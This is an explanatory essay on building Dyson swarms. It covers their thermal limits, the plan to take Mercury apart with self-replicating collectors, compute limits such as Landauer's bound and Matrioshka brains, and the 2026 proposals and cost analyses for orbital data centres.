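A sphere can't store much of its waste heat, since 800 years of sunlight would be enough to take Jupiter apart. The temperature of a complete sphere of radius R that radiates only outward follows from the Sun's own surface temperature, 5,772 kelvin, and radius, R☉:

T = 5,772 × √(R☉/R).

This gives 394 kelvin at the Earth's distance from the Sun and 633 kelvin (360 degrees Celsius) at Mercury's, which is hot enough to melt lead and far too hot for ordinary silicon solar cells.

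The first collectors in a swarm would be cooler than those in a filled-in swarm because they can radiate heat into space from both sides. An isolated flat panel at Mercury's distance that absorbs all the light reaching it would settle at about 532 kelvin. As the swarm fills in, the side facing the Sun also faces other hot collectors instead of cold space, and the panel's temperature rises towards 633 kelvin. Builders would have to design the early collectors for the higher temperature or move them farther out later.

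A larger sphere is cooler but gives off just as much power. Wright calculates that material with the mass of Jupiter, spread into a film about 10 nanometres thick, could form a shell 9,000 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The shell would be only a few degrees above absolute zero but would still glow faintly in microwaves. Sunlight would blow away a film that thin unless something held it in place.

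A sphere could beam most of its energy away as radio waves or laser light, which carry very little entropy (the disorder that heat carries and that no machine can destroy). Even then, a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to emit at least 3 percent of the Sun's output as heat, at a temperature of about 160 kelvin. Astronomers look for this heat in infrared searches.

### Size, temperature and usable work

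A larger, cooler sphere can get more useful work out of the same sunlight. An engine takes in heat at a high temperature and discards some of it at a lower one, and the colder the place where it discards the heat, the more it can turn into work. Wright finds that the largest possible share for a Dyson sphere is

1 − T/T☉,

where T☉ is the temperature of the Sun's surface. This is the Carnot limit, the ceiling for any heat engine. To get near it, a sphere would need devices that let light through in one direction without returning any, and a long series of engines working at slightly different temperatures. Wright also gives a lower figure, 1 − √(T/T☉), for heat engines that have to run at a practical speed. The table applies both formulas to complete spheres.

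| Radius, in Earth–Sun distances | Temperature | Area compared with a sphere at the Earth's distance | Ideal share of usable work | Practical heat engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,245 K | 0.01 | 78 percent | 54 percent |
| 0.39 (Mercury) | 633 K | 0.15 | 89 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 (Earth) | 394 K | 1 | 93 percent | 74 percent |
| 5.2 (Jupiter) | 173 K | 27 | 97 percent | 83 percent |

Enlarging the sphere from Mercury's distance to the Earth's takes nearly seven times as much material but raises the share of energy it can ideally use by only four percentage points. In general, halving the energy a sphere leaves unused takes 16 times as much material. Wright concludes that limited mass is usually best spent on a small, hot sphere. A swarm too small to catch most of the light works best as close to the star as its machinery can survive.

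This result is based on thermodynamics, and engineering constraints could easily change it. At 1,245 kelvin, aluminium melts and conventional electronics don't work. Builders might accept a larger, cooler sphere so they could use cheaper materials. The design also depends on the sphere's purpose. Dyson's shell had to be larger and much cooler to be habitable.

Builders could also nest several spheres, each running on heat from the one inside it. Wright calculates that five spheres, at temperatures from 1,000 down to 10 kelvin, could together do work equal to 3.56 times the Sun's output. The total exceeds the Sun's output because each sphere reuses the same energy at a lower temperature. But the coldest sphere would be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and would have more than two million times the area of a sphere at the Earth's distance. The innermost three would provide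 2.2 times the Sun's output and extend to about 15 times the Earth's distance, between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. Nesting helps with habitats and most industry, but Wright finds no benefit for computers that run at the physical limit of efficiency.

A close or highly reflective sphere would also send energy back to the Sun. Wright finds that if a large shell reflected a third of the light, absorbed a third and let a third through, the Sun's surface would have to shine 50 percent more brightly to get rid of the returned energy. Over long periods, enough returned heat could make a star expand and dim.

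These thermal limits don't rule out a Dyson sphere, but the mechanical limits affect its three forms very differently. A rigid shell is impossible with any material made of atoms. A bubble is consistent with known physics, but its collectors would need about a hundredth of the mass per unit area of the best solar sail in the table above, and they would probably have to steer. A swarm is possible with collectors no lighter or stronger than today's satellites, if its builders can make enough of them and keep them from colliding.

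## Taking Mercury apart to build a swarm

The builders of a swarm need material and a way to get it off whatever body it comes from. According to *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023), Dyson argued in 1966 that a civilisation could take planets apart. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out a schedule for doing this to Mercury, which has strong sunlight, weak gravity and no air. Pulling the whole planet apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. At the start, though, the builders can capture only a tiny part of the Sun's output. Under the plan, they therefore begin with a small solar array, use its power to mine and launch rock, and turn the rock into more collectors, which provide power to launch more rock.

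### The plan and its assumptions

Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight that hits them to Mercury as usable power.
- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
- A tenth of the power lifts material into space. The rest breaks chemical bonds, reprocesses material or goes to waste.
- Turning rock into collectors and moving them to the right orbits takes five years.
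- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

The collectors are mostly mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. A sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass spread over that area would be 3.92 kilograms per square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this "ample" and expect a much thinner film, about 0.001 millimetres, on a network of stiffer struts. The builders turn the other half of the planet into heat engines and solar cells, or discard it.

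### Rebuilding the 31 years

A few lines of arithmetic come close to the published result. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,090 watts per square metre.

- The first square kilometre receives 9.1 × 10^9 watts and delivers a third of that, 3.0 × 10^9 watts.
- A tenth of this power, 3.0 × 10^8 watts, goes into lifting.
- Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the array lifts 34 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year.
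- In five years it lifts 5.3 × 10^9 kilograms, and half of that is usable.
- At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the usable half makes about 680 square kilometres of new collectors.

Each five-year cycle therefore multiplies the collecting area by about 680. Six cycles take 30 years and give 680^6, or about 10^17, square kilometres, which is more than the 4.2 × 10^16 needed for a full sphere.

In practice the collectors would not arrive in batches. Each would start powering new launches as soon as it was ready. If A(t) is the area in square kilometres after t years, the same assumptions give

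A′(t) = 135 × A(t − 5).

Each square kilometre in service adds 135 more for every year it works, after a five-year delay. Growth soon becomes steadily exponential, doubling about every eight months. The swarm uses up Mercury in 36 years, with 98 percent of the mass leaving in the last four. The published figure lies between the results of the two rough versions.

The equation also shows which assumptions matter.

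| Change to the plan | Time to remove Mercury |
|---|---|
| None | 36 years |
| Processing takes one year | 10 years |
| Processing takes fifty years | 240 years |
| The first array is 1,000 times larger | 29 years |
| Each kilogram takes ten times as much energy | 59 years |

The total time is fairly insensitive to energy because, in this model, a square metre of collector takes only 2.7 days to gather the energy used to make and launch it. Almost all of the 31 years is spent waiting for rock to be turned into collectors, and the five-year processing time is an assumption that isn't based on any design. Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details are "not all that important" as long as the feedback loop works. That is true of the size of the first array, but varying the processing time alone gives totals from a decade to more than two centuries.

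The loop is essential because Mercury intercepts too little sunlight to power a fast disassembly without the swarm. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* considers machines that run on the sunlight falling on Mercury's day side and only have to break rock into its elements, which takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram. Even with perfect efficiency and no launching, they would take about 600,000 years to break down the whole planet.

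Solar panels on Mercury's surface could still speed up the early years. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay on the plan's weak points, discusses how far the builders could get by covering the planet with panels before launching anything. Mercury intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and by the equation above, the swarm wouldn't intercept that much until year 19. The ground stage would be quicker if the panel factories could spread over the surface before then.

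### The machines the plan leaves out

The model includes collectors but not the mines, launchers and factories, which have to multiply just as fast. An eight-month doubling time is shorter than the one year assumed for NASA's lunar factory, a much smaller system that also needed near-complete closure. If the machinery on Mercury started at the same 34 kilograms a second but could double only once a year, removing the planet would take about 48 years. With a five-year doubling time, it would take about 225 years.

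Towards the end of the continuous version, Mercury loses mass at a rate that would use up the whole planet in about a year. Averaged over the original surface, that is about 500 tonnes an hour from every square metre, enough to lower the ground by more than two kilometres a day. A commenter on a video script by Rational Animations, a channel that retold the plan for a general audience, estimated a thousand tonnes an hour and doubted that a flock of small robots was the best way to do it. The launched rock would carry kinetic energy away from each square metre at a rate of more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station.

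No known law of physics forbids taking Mercury apart. Armstrong and Sandberg argue for the plan by saying that a major government could plausibly set up a small mining operation there today, with a factory in orbit, and that the full plan is an automated version of this. But a small mine can spread its equipment out and move it when the ground gives way, while in the last years of the full plan the equipment would cover the planet and stand on ground that was disappearing beneath it. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention cooling the planet's hot, partly liquid core as an unsolved problem. Sandberg has since said that his main headache is scheduling, meaning how many machines of each type to build at each stage. He would like to see a detailed model of how raw material becomes collectors.

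### Why Mercury would overheat

Heat is a more basic difficulty. If a tenth of the power lifts material and the other nine-tenths ends up as heat at the surface, then removing Mercury releases nine times its binding energy there:

9 × 1.8 × 10^30 = 1.6 × 10^31 joules.

That averages 1.7 billion watts per square metre over four years and Mercury's 7.5 × 10^13 square metres of surface. Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law (σT⁴), a surface has to be at about 13,000 kelvin to radiate that much, which is more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun and too hot for any solid to exist.

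Such a temperature would not violate the second law of thermodynamics, though one critic of the plan has argued that it would. Mirrors and lenses cannot use sunlight to make anything hotter than the Sun's surface, but the plan first turns sunlight into electricity or a beam and sheds waste heat across the swarm. Power delivered this way has no such temperature limit. However, the heat would melt the machinery on Mercury.

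If the builders instead hold the surface at a chosen temperature, they can work only as fast as it sheds heat. The table gives the time to remove the whole planet at that temperature. These times assume a constant radiating area, but the area would shrink with the planet, so the real times would be longer.

| Surface temperature | 90 percent of power lost as heat | 50 percent lost | 10 percent lost |
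|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 120,000 years | 13,000 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K (rock and iron melt) | 7,600 years | 840 years | 93 years |
| 3,000 K (iron and rock boil) | 1,500 years | 170 years | 18 years |
| 4,000 K (the most heat-resistant solids melt) | 470 years | 53 years | 6 years |

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* does this calculation assuming 50 percent losses and concludes that the job would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years. The limit would start to slow the work about two decades in, when the swarm was still a tiny fraction of its final size. At 1,000 kelvin, which is too hot for ordinary electronics, finishing in four years would require losing no more than 0.03 percent of the lifting energy as heat on the planet.

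### Ways round the heat

The best way to limit the heat on Mercury is to do as little as possible on the surface. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a factory in orbit. Moving all the refining there would take most of the heat away from the planet, because radiators in space can be as large as needed. Only digging, launching and receiving power would remain on Mercury.

Cutting the losses from those steps is harder. An electromagnetic gun with superconducting coils can in theory turn nearly all its electricity into motion, but superconductors have to be far colder than the ground they would stand on. In *Planetary Dismantlement*, a mailing-list exchange, one participant proposed beaming power down with lasers tuned to a colour that solar cells absorb well, and guessed that 70 to 90 percent would become electricity. Even at the upper end, a tenth of the power turns to heat at the receiver, so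 the right-hand column of the table is about the best such a system could achieve. The receivers would also be the hottest part of the installation, and solar cells work badly when hot.

Storing the heat inside Mercury wouldn't work. Warming one kilogram of rock by one degree takes about 500 joules, so 1.6 × 10^31 joules would heat the whole planet by nearly 100,000 degrees if it stayed intact. Heat also travels only about 25 metres through rock in a decade.

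*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests accelerating rock above the surface rather than on it. Machines on the ground would toss rock a few hundred metres up, where a large metal scoop on a low, fast orbit would catch it. The collision would heat the scoop, which could cool in space before its next pass. But the rock would hit at more than four kilometres a second, with enough energy to melt itself, and nobody has worked out how large the scoop would have to be to survive. Another suggestion is to blast rock off with antimatter. No equipment would have to stay on the surface, so the ground could get hot enough to destroy a launcher, and at that temperature it would cool much faster between blasts, but the antimatter would have to be made first.

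### Using a thousandth of the planet

Lighter collectors would help more than any of these ideas. The 0.001-millimetre iron film that Armstrong and Sandberg expect weighs

7,874 kg/m³ × 0.000001 m = 7.9 grams per square metre.

A film covering the full sphere would have a mass of 3.3 × 10^20 kilograms, a thousandth of Mercury's mass. It would still be about five times too heavy for sunlight to hold it up against the Sun's gravity, so it could orbit in the usual way.

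If half the lifted rock is still waste, the builders have to lift 6.6 × 10^20 kilograms. With Mercury's surface at 1,000 kelvin, that takes about 400 years if 90 percent of the power turns to heat on the planet, 45 years if half does, and 5 years if a tenth does. Building a thin swarm and putting factories in orbit therefore shortens the heat-limited schedule to the original few decades or less.

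A thin swarm could also be built without mining the core. Mercury is about 70 percent metal, but nearly all the iron is deep inside. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* gives the crust's composition as 1 percent iron, 29 percent silicon, 10 percent magnesium and 7 percent aluminium. An aluminium film of the same thickness would weigh 1.1 × 10^20 kilograms, a third as much as an iron one. The crust is about 35 kilometres thick, and its top 8 kilometres or so contain enough aluminium. Builders of the half-millimetre version would have to dig through hundreds of kilometres of rock to reach most of the metal they need.

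Estimates of a swarm's mass that count only the film leave out the engines needed to turn the mirrors' light into power. A complete swarm at one-third efficiency delivers 1.3 × 10^26 watts. If its heat engines weighed about as much for their power as a car engine does, roughly 1.3 kilograms per kilowatt, they would use up the other half of Mercury. The thin film makes the mirrors about 500 times lighter than the half-millimetre sheet. To match that saving, the engines and their radiators would have to weigh less than 3 grams per kilowatt.

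Sandberg now favours a foil swarm held up by sunlight, with heat engines that generate power. He expects it to need only the largest asteroids and to leave Mercury whole. Those asteroids could supply the foil, but the engines would have to be far lighter than any that exist. Even the whole asteroid belt, at about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, would provide only 19 grams for each kilowatt of a complete swarm. Films made of solar cells would need no engines, provided someone can make cells about a thousandth of a millimetre thick that work at several hundred degrees Celsius. A partial swarm is much easier. At 1 percent coverage, engines at 1.3 kilograms per kilowatt would weigh 1.7 × 10^21 kilograms, which is less than the mass of the belt.

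### Asteroids, the Moon and Mars

Asteroids have very weak gravity. Lifting a kilogram off Ceres, the largest, takes about 0.13 megajoules, about 70 times less than on Mercury. The material is also spread over many bodies, and *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests that this would make the heat easier to radiate. That is true of small asteroids, but Ceres alone holds about two-fifths of the belt's mass and has only a twenty-seventh of Mercury's surface area, so refining everything on Ceres would make overheating worse. The better argument for Ceres is that lifting rock there takes so little energy that factories can be placed anywhere.

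Sunlight in the asteroid belt is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so each early collector would gather much less energy. The finished collectors would have to stay there or travel a long way inwards, perhaps by tilting against the sunlight as solar sails do. The belt's small mass is also a limit. According to *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024), a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, one millimetre thick and as dense as water, would have about 150 times the mass of the belt.

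The Moon has much more material than the belt and is days from Earth. Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes less than a third as much energy as lifting it off Mercury. The thin iron film would have about half a percent of the Moon's mass, equal to a layer three kilometres deep over its whole surface. Some engineering studies cover smaller projects. *SPS Built of Lunar Material*, a report for the Space Studies Institute, compared ways of generating electricity on satellites made from lunar soil. Flat silicon cells needed the least material from Earth of the options compared, which included gallium arsenide cells and heat engines.

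*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* argues for using Mars instead of Mercury. Entering orbit around Mercury requires a speed change of 12.6 kilometres a second, compared with 2.8 for Mars. The European and Japanese BepiColombo mission, launched in 2018, was planned to reach Mercury after seven years and nine planetary flybys, while NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter reached Mars in seven months. Mars also has milder temperatures and a crust with 14 percent iron. However, a collector at Mars needs 23 times the area of one at Mercury to produce the same power.

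These are good reasons to choose Mars for a project supplied from Earth, but they matter less once a factory can copy itself, because then only the seed has to come from Earth. The Mars plan is also much smaller than the Mercury one. Its 5.5 billion satellites, built over fifty years, would supply about 18 terawatts, roughly what humanity used in 2019.

### Silicon and scarce elements

Engineers already know how to make silicon solar cells, so Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, asked what a swarm of them would require. His preferred design would cover 22 percent of a sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would keep the cells cool enough to work and warm the Earth by less than 3 degrees. It would deliver 4 percent of the Sun's power and use 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon.

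The silicon layer would be 0.2 millimetres thick, about the same as an ordinary solar cell, but it would weigh 40 percent as much as Mercury. If the rocky 30 percent of the planet has the same composition as the crust, it contains about 3 × 10^22 kilograms of silicon, less than a quarter of what the design needs. Peters told pv magazine that the solar system as a whole has enough material and that there are several ways to gather it. He also called the project, at least today, "absurd and comical". His result shows how much the mass depends on distance from the Sun. A sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's, so cool, conventional cells need far more material than hot ones close to the Sun.

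Elements that a collector needs only in traces could run out first. At one milligram per square metre, a full sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need 4 × 10^16 kilograms of an element, or about 0.13 parts per million of the planet's mass. Silver makes up less than 0.1 parts per million of the Earth's crust, and today's solar panels use a gram or more per square metre, mostly for electrical contacts. If Mercury is no richer in silver, the sphere would need thousands of times more than the planet contains. The builders could use aluminium or copper contacts instead, as some manufacturers already do, but they would have to make a similar substitution for every rare ingredient of the cells, control electronics and thrusters.

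### Wear and replacement

Radiation, heat and small meteoroids would wear out the collectors, in addition to the collisions within the swarm that Lacki calculated. If each collector lasted 30 years, maintaining a complete swarm of half-millimetre-thick collectors would require replacing 5.5 × 10^21 kilograms a year, more than twice the mass of the asteroid belt. A swarm made of the thin film would need about 10^19 kilograms a year.

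A collector quickly generates as much energy as it took to build, so energy is no obstacle, but the swarm would have to recycle almost all of its material. If collectors lasted 30 years and the builders recovered 99 percent of the material from each one, half of the swarm would be gone after about 2,000 years without a fresh supply. At 99.9 percent, it would take about 20,000 years. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* predicts that maintenance and decay would produce extensive debris from any such structure, from large fragments down to dust. The swarm's owners would therefore need to keep some of Mercury, or another supply, in reserve.

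### Estimates of the total time

Published and unpublished estimates of construction time differ mainly in how much they build and how fast they let industry grow.

| Estimate | What it builds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg | A complete swarm from half of Mercury | 31 years to remove the planet |
| Stone | A complete swarm, probably from asteroids | 20 to 60 years |
| *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* | Enough satellites at Mars for humanity's 2019 energy use | 50 years |

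Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, has rebuilt the Mercury model and tried other inputs. He thinks builders are unlikely to take Mercury apart and considers metal-rich and stony asteroids more plausible sources of material. His version can account for refining, place the swarm closer to the Sun and vary how long each collector takes to make. He concludes that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, a range he describes as his subjective opinion. He hasn't published the model, partly because it is unfinished and partly because he worries about the effect of showing that swarms are easier to build than people think.

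Stone considers five years of processing far too long for an economy with very capable AI and robots, and imagines it taking days to weeks. With a processing time of one week, the equation above gives about nine months to take Mercury apart. His minimum of 20 years must therefore come from something else, such as refining, infrastructure or a cautious choice of inputs, but an outsider cannot tell which. He suspects that the limit may be a rare material, such as an ingredient of the onboard computers or the argon that ion thrusters use.

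*IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) gives a much slower estimate, saying that construction would probably take much longer than 1,000 years. It compares the project to cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, which took between 100 and 1,000 years to build. Those are poor guides to an industry whose machines build more machines, but more than a millennium is a reasonable guess for the sphere the paper considers. That sphere has the mass of Jupiter, about 6,000 times that of Mercury, and Dyson had already calculated that taking Jupiter apart would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years.

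The time needed for more modest projects also depends on the assumed doubling time. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) proposes a giant sunshade with a carbon tether of 6 × 10^18 kilograms, about a fiftieth of the mass of the thin iron film. Drones on Ceres would start by making one tonne a year and double their capacity every year, and the paper allows 50 years for the job. Fifty doublings give a total of about 10^18 kilograms, so the tether needs two or three more, which would add only two or three years. If the drones took ten years to double their capacity, the same job would take about five centuries.

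## Computing in space, from orbital data centres to a whole star's power

A complete swarm would deliver far more power than people could use for heating, transport and lighting. Writers on AI usually expect its owners to use most of that power for computation. An AI with more hardware can run faster or run more copies of itself, and software minds would need computing power instead of food and land. Nearly all the energy computers use ends up as heat, so thermodynamics limits how much computation a star can power.

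### The minimum energy of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information. Suppose it resets a memory cell to zero and keeps no record of what was there. The cell had two possible states before and has one afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which at temperature T means taking in heat of at least

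E = kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If the Sun's full output went into erasing bits at that temperature, the rate would be

3.8 × 10^26 W / (2.9 × 10^-21 J) ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

A Dyson sphere around the Sun that radiates all its heat at 300 kelvin would have a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Halving the temperature would halve the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so the same power could erase twice as many bits, but the sphere would need 16 times the area to radiate its heat.

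Today's chips use far more energy than this limit requires. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses up to 700 watts to perform about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second. Each operation takes about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, though the comparison is loose because an operation handles many bits. Even with H100s, the Sun's output would support about 5 × 10^38 operations a second.

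Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase much. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a machine can do any calculation in steps it can undo, which in principle need almost no energy. A reversible computer could therefore perform far more than 10^47 operations a second on the Sun's power. But it would have to run slowly, store or undo its intermediate results, and still erase the traces of any errors it corrects. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

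### Matrioshka brains

In the late 1990s Robert Bradbury proposed building nested Dyson spheres out of computers. He called this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another.

Whether the extra shells help depends on how good the computers are. In a steady state, the star's whole power L flows through every shell. A shell that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂ can do work of up to L(1 − T₂/T₁). Dividing by kT₂ ln 2 gives the number of bits it can erase each second:

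(L / k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁).

The next shell takes in heat at T₂ and gives it off at T₃, so it contributes (L / k ln 2) × (1/T₃ − 1/T₂). Adding the two contributions cancels the T₂ terms. However many shells there are, the only temperatures left in the total are those of the star and the outermost shell, so a single shell at the outermost temperature could erase just as many bits. This simple version treats radiation as ordinary heat, but it agrees with Wright's finding that nesting does not help computers at the physical limit.

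Nesting does help cruder computers that use a fixed amount of energy per operation at any temperature. The amount they can compute depends on the total work the shells do, and several shells can do more work than one. The first Matrioshka brains, if anyone built them, would presumably contain computers of this kind.

Communication across a Matrioshka brain would also be slow. Light takes nearly half an hour to cross the 300-kelvin sphere and hours to cross the colder shells. The hardware might suit a very large number of separate minds, or a single mind that does most of its work locally, better than a mind whose parts must all stay synchronized.

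### Bostrom's estimates for the reachable universe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, used these quantities to estimate how much computation the future could hold. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he multiplied three numbers:

- Probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed could reach about 2 × 10^20 stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range.
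- A Dyson sphere around each star could power about 10^47 operations a second, taking one operation as one erasure at 300 kelvin.
- A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, or 32 billion years.

The product is about 10^85 operations. Bostrom supposed that running a human mind as software takes 10^18 operations a second, so a 100-year life takes about 10^27 operations. The total would be enough for 10^58 lives.

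He called 10^85 a lower bound, because reversible computers, colder temperatures or other sources of energy could raise it. But the bound assumes a civilisation that can already build the probes, the spheres and computers that run at Landauer's limit, and that uses every star it can reach. If the probes travel at half the speed of light, the number of stars falls to about 6 × 10^18, which cuts the total by a factor of 30. Using H100s instead of ideal computers cuts it by a factor of more than a hundred million.

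Bostrom's earlier estimate, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), was lower. It covered only the local supercluster of galaxies, with 10^13 stars, and used Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations a second per star. At 10^17 operations a second per mind, that would support 10^38 people at a time. The two figures for a single star differ by a factor of 100,000, mainly because the lower one is based on a proposed type of hardware and the higher one on a thermodynamic limit.

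### SpaceX's satellites

Companies are now developing orbital data centres, which are satellites, or groups of satellites, that would orbit the Earth and run computing hardware on solar power. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million of these satellites. The application described the network as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", as quoted in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

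The FCC approved part of the application on 25 November and put off a decision on the rest. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) lists the deadlines for the Starmind network: one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full number by 2040. SpaceX would have to add 250,000 satellites a year between 2038 and 2040, about 100 times the number it launched in 2025, and also replace old ones. The licence does not show that SpaceX has put any of the satellites into service.

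SpaceX presented a design for the first version, AI1, in June. It would be 20 metres tall with a 70-metre wingspan, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). It would have 150 kilowatts of computing and a liquid-cooled radiator, according to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026), though the article describes plans, not a launch. Heffernan (2026) reports in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* that Nvidia had unveiled a computer for the satellites, Kyber Galaxy, by December. The figures in that title work out to 175 kilowatts per satellite, slightly more than the June design.

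In August Musk told investors that SpaceX would build satellite factories on the Moon, staffed largely by robots, "faster than you think". Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, quotes a construction scientist, Patrick Suermann, who considers the idea reasonable because launching from the Moon takes less fuel. Kovac also notes that the infrastructure would be extremely expensive and that SpaceX's space business had just lost $542 million in a quarter. When SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, he wrote that lunar factories with a mass driver could send out 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year. He has also described Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, as a future von Neumann machine.

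| Part of the plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Starship, the rocket that would launch the satellites | In flight tests; it released 20 communications satellites on one flight |
| AI1 satellite | Published design |
| Network of a million satellites | Partial licence, with a first deadline in 2033 |
| Satellite factories on the Moon | Announced to investors |
| Lunar mass driver | Statement by Musk |
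| Self-replicating robots | Statement by Musk |

SpaceX has not announced a figure for closure, so it is unclear how much the lunar factories and robots would still need from Earth.

### Google and other companies

Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. It would put Google's AI chips on satellites in an orbit that follows the line between day and night, where their solar panels would almost always be in sunlight. The satellites would fly within about a kilometre of one another, because laser links carry much more data over short distances. Google planned to launch two prototypes in early 2027.

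Small computers are already working in orbit, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2025, the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an H100 chip. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in space. These missions show that ordinary AI hardware can run in orbit, but they are too small to test whether running it there is worth the money.

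### What launch would have to cost

The economic argument for orbit is mostly about electricity. A panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and it needs no batteries for the night. Against this, somebody has to launch it. Forethought puts the present cost of launch at about $1,500 per kilogram and finds three thresholds below that:

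- At about $250, solar power in space costs the same as off-grid solar power on Earth.
- At about $100, a whole orbital data centre costs about the same as one on the ground.
- At about $50, power in space is cheaper than any source now available on Earth.

Forethought compared the cost of a gigawatt of computing over five years in six scenarios. Each includes $25.6 billion for the computing hardware itself.

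| Scenario | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with solar and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with solar and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

At a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, orbit is only 5 percent cheaper than the solar-and-gas option, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. The two cheapest orbital scenarios also assume servers and cooling equipment that are lighter than today's. Forethought estimates SpaceX's own cost per flight, but Google or Starcloud would have to pay SpaceX's price, which could be considerably higher while no other company has a comparable rocket.

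Reaching $100 would require a Starship whose two stages each fly about ten times. By early 2026 SpaceX had reflown a booster but had not caught or reused the upper stage, whose heat shield must survive more than 1,400 degrees Celsius during reentry. Forethought expects launches to become cheap and frequent enough within three to five years if development stays on track.

### Cooling one satellite

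People often object that a data centre in a vacuum would overheat. The size of the radiator that one AI1 would need is easy to estimate. Forethought considers a flat white panel that radiates from both sides. At 20 degrees Celsius, each square metre of panel emits 770 watts and absorbs 137 from the Sun and the Earth, which leaves 633 watts of useful cooling. The area for 150 kilowatts is therefore

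150,000 W / 633 W per square metre ≈ 237 square metres,

slightly less than a tennis court. At 40 degrees, it falls to 173 square metres. The solar array would have to be much larger. At the output per square metre that Forethought gives for SpaceX's newest Starlink satellites, 150 kilowatts takes about 765 square metres, or a strip 70 metres long and 11 metres wide.

Forethought's formula slightly underestimates how large the radiator must be. It assumes that white paint absorbs only 9 percent of the Earth's infrared glow, the same fraction as it absorbs of sunlight. But a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, and correcting for this makes the required panel at 20 degrees about 8 percent larger. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun would more than offset this increase.

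The radiators' weight is a bigger uncertainty than their area. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so cooling one AI1 with them would take 11.5 tonnes. Forethought expects carbon-fibre panels to shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut this to about 860 kilograms. Nobody has flown such panels at this scale, though NASA has tested related ones on the ground. With the Space Station's technology and launch at $100 per kilogram, cooling would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt, enough to eliminate orbit's advantage in the table. With the lighter panels, cooling would be about 2 percent of the total cost.

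### Broken chips and slow links

On the ground, a technician replaces a failed chip within hours. In orbit it stays broken, and the solar panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought bases its estimate on a cluster of 16,384 H100s at Meta, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. It assumes that satellites would lose 9 percent of their computing each year:

0.91^5 = 0.62,

so 38 percent would be gone after five years. Forethought adds 38 percent to the cost of launch and of everything except the chips to allow for this. That may be slightly harsh, since the satellites would still have about 80 percent of their original computing on average over the period.

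The failure rate is much less certain. Counting all 419 failures over 54 days gives about 17 percent a year, so the 9 percent presumably leaves out faults that don't destroy a chip. If satellites lost 17 percent of their computing each year, only 39 percent would be left after five years. Radiation could raise the failure rate, though in Google's tests on the ground, its chips survived about 20 times the dose expected over five years.

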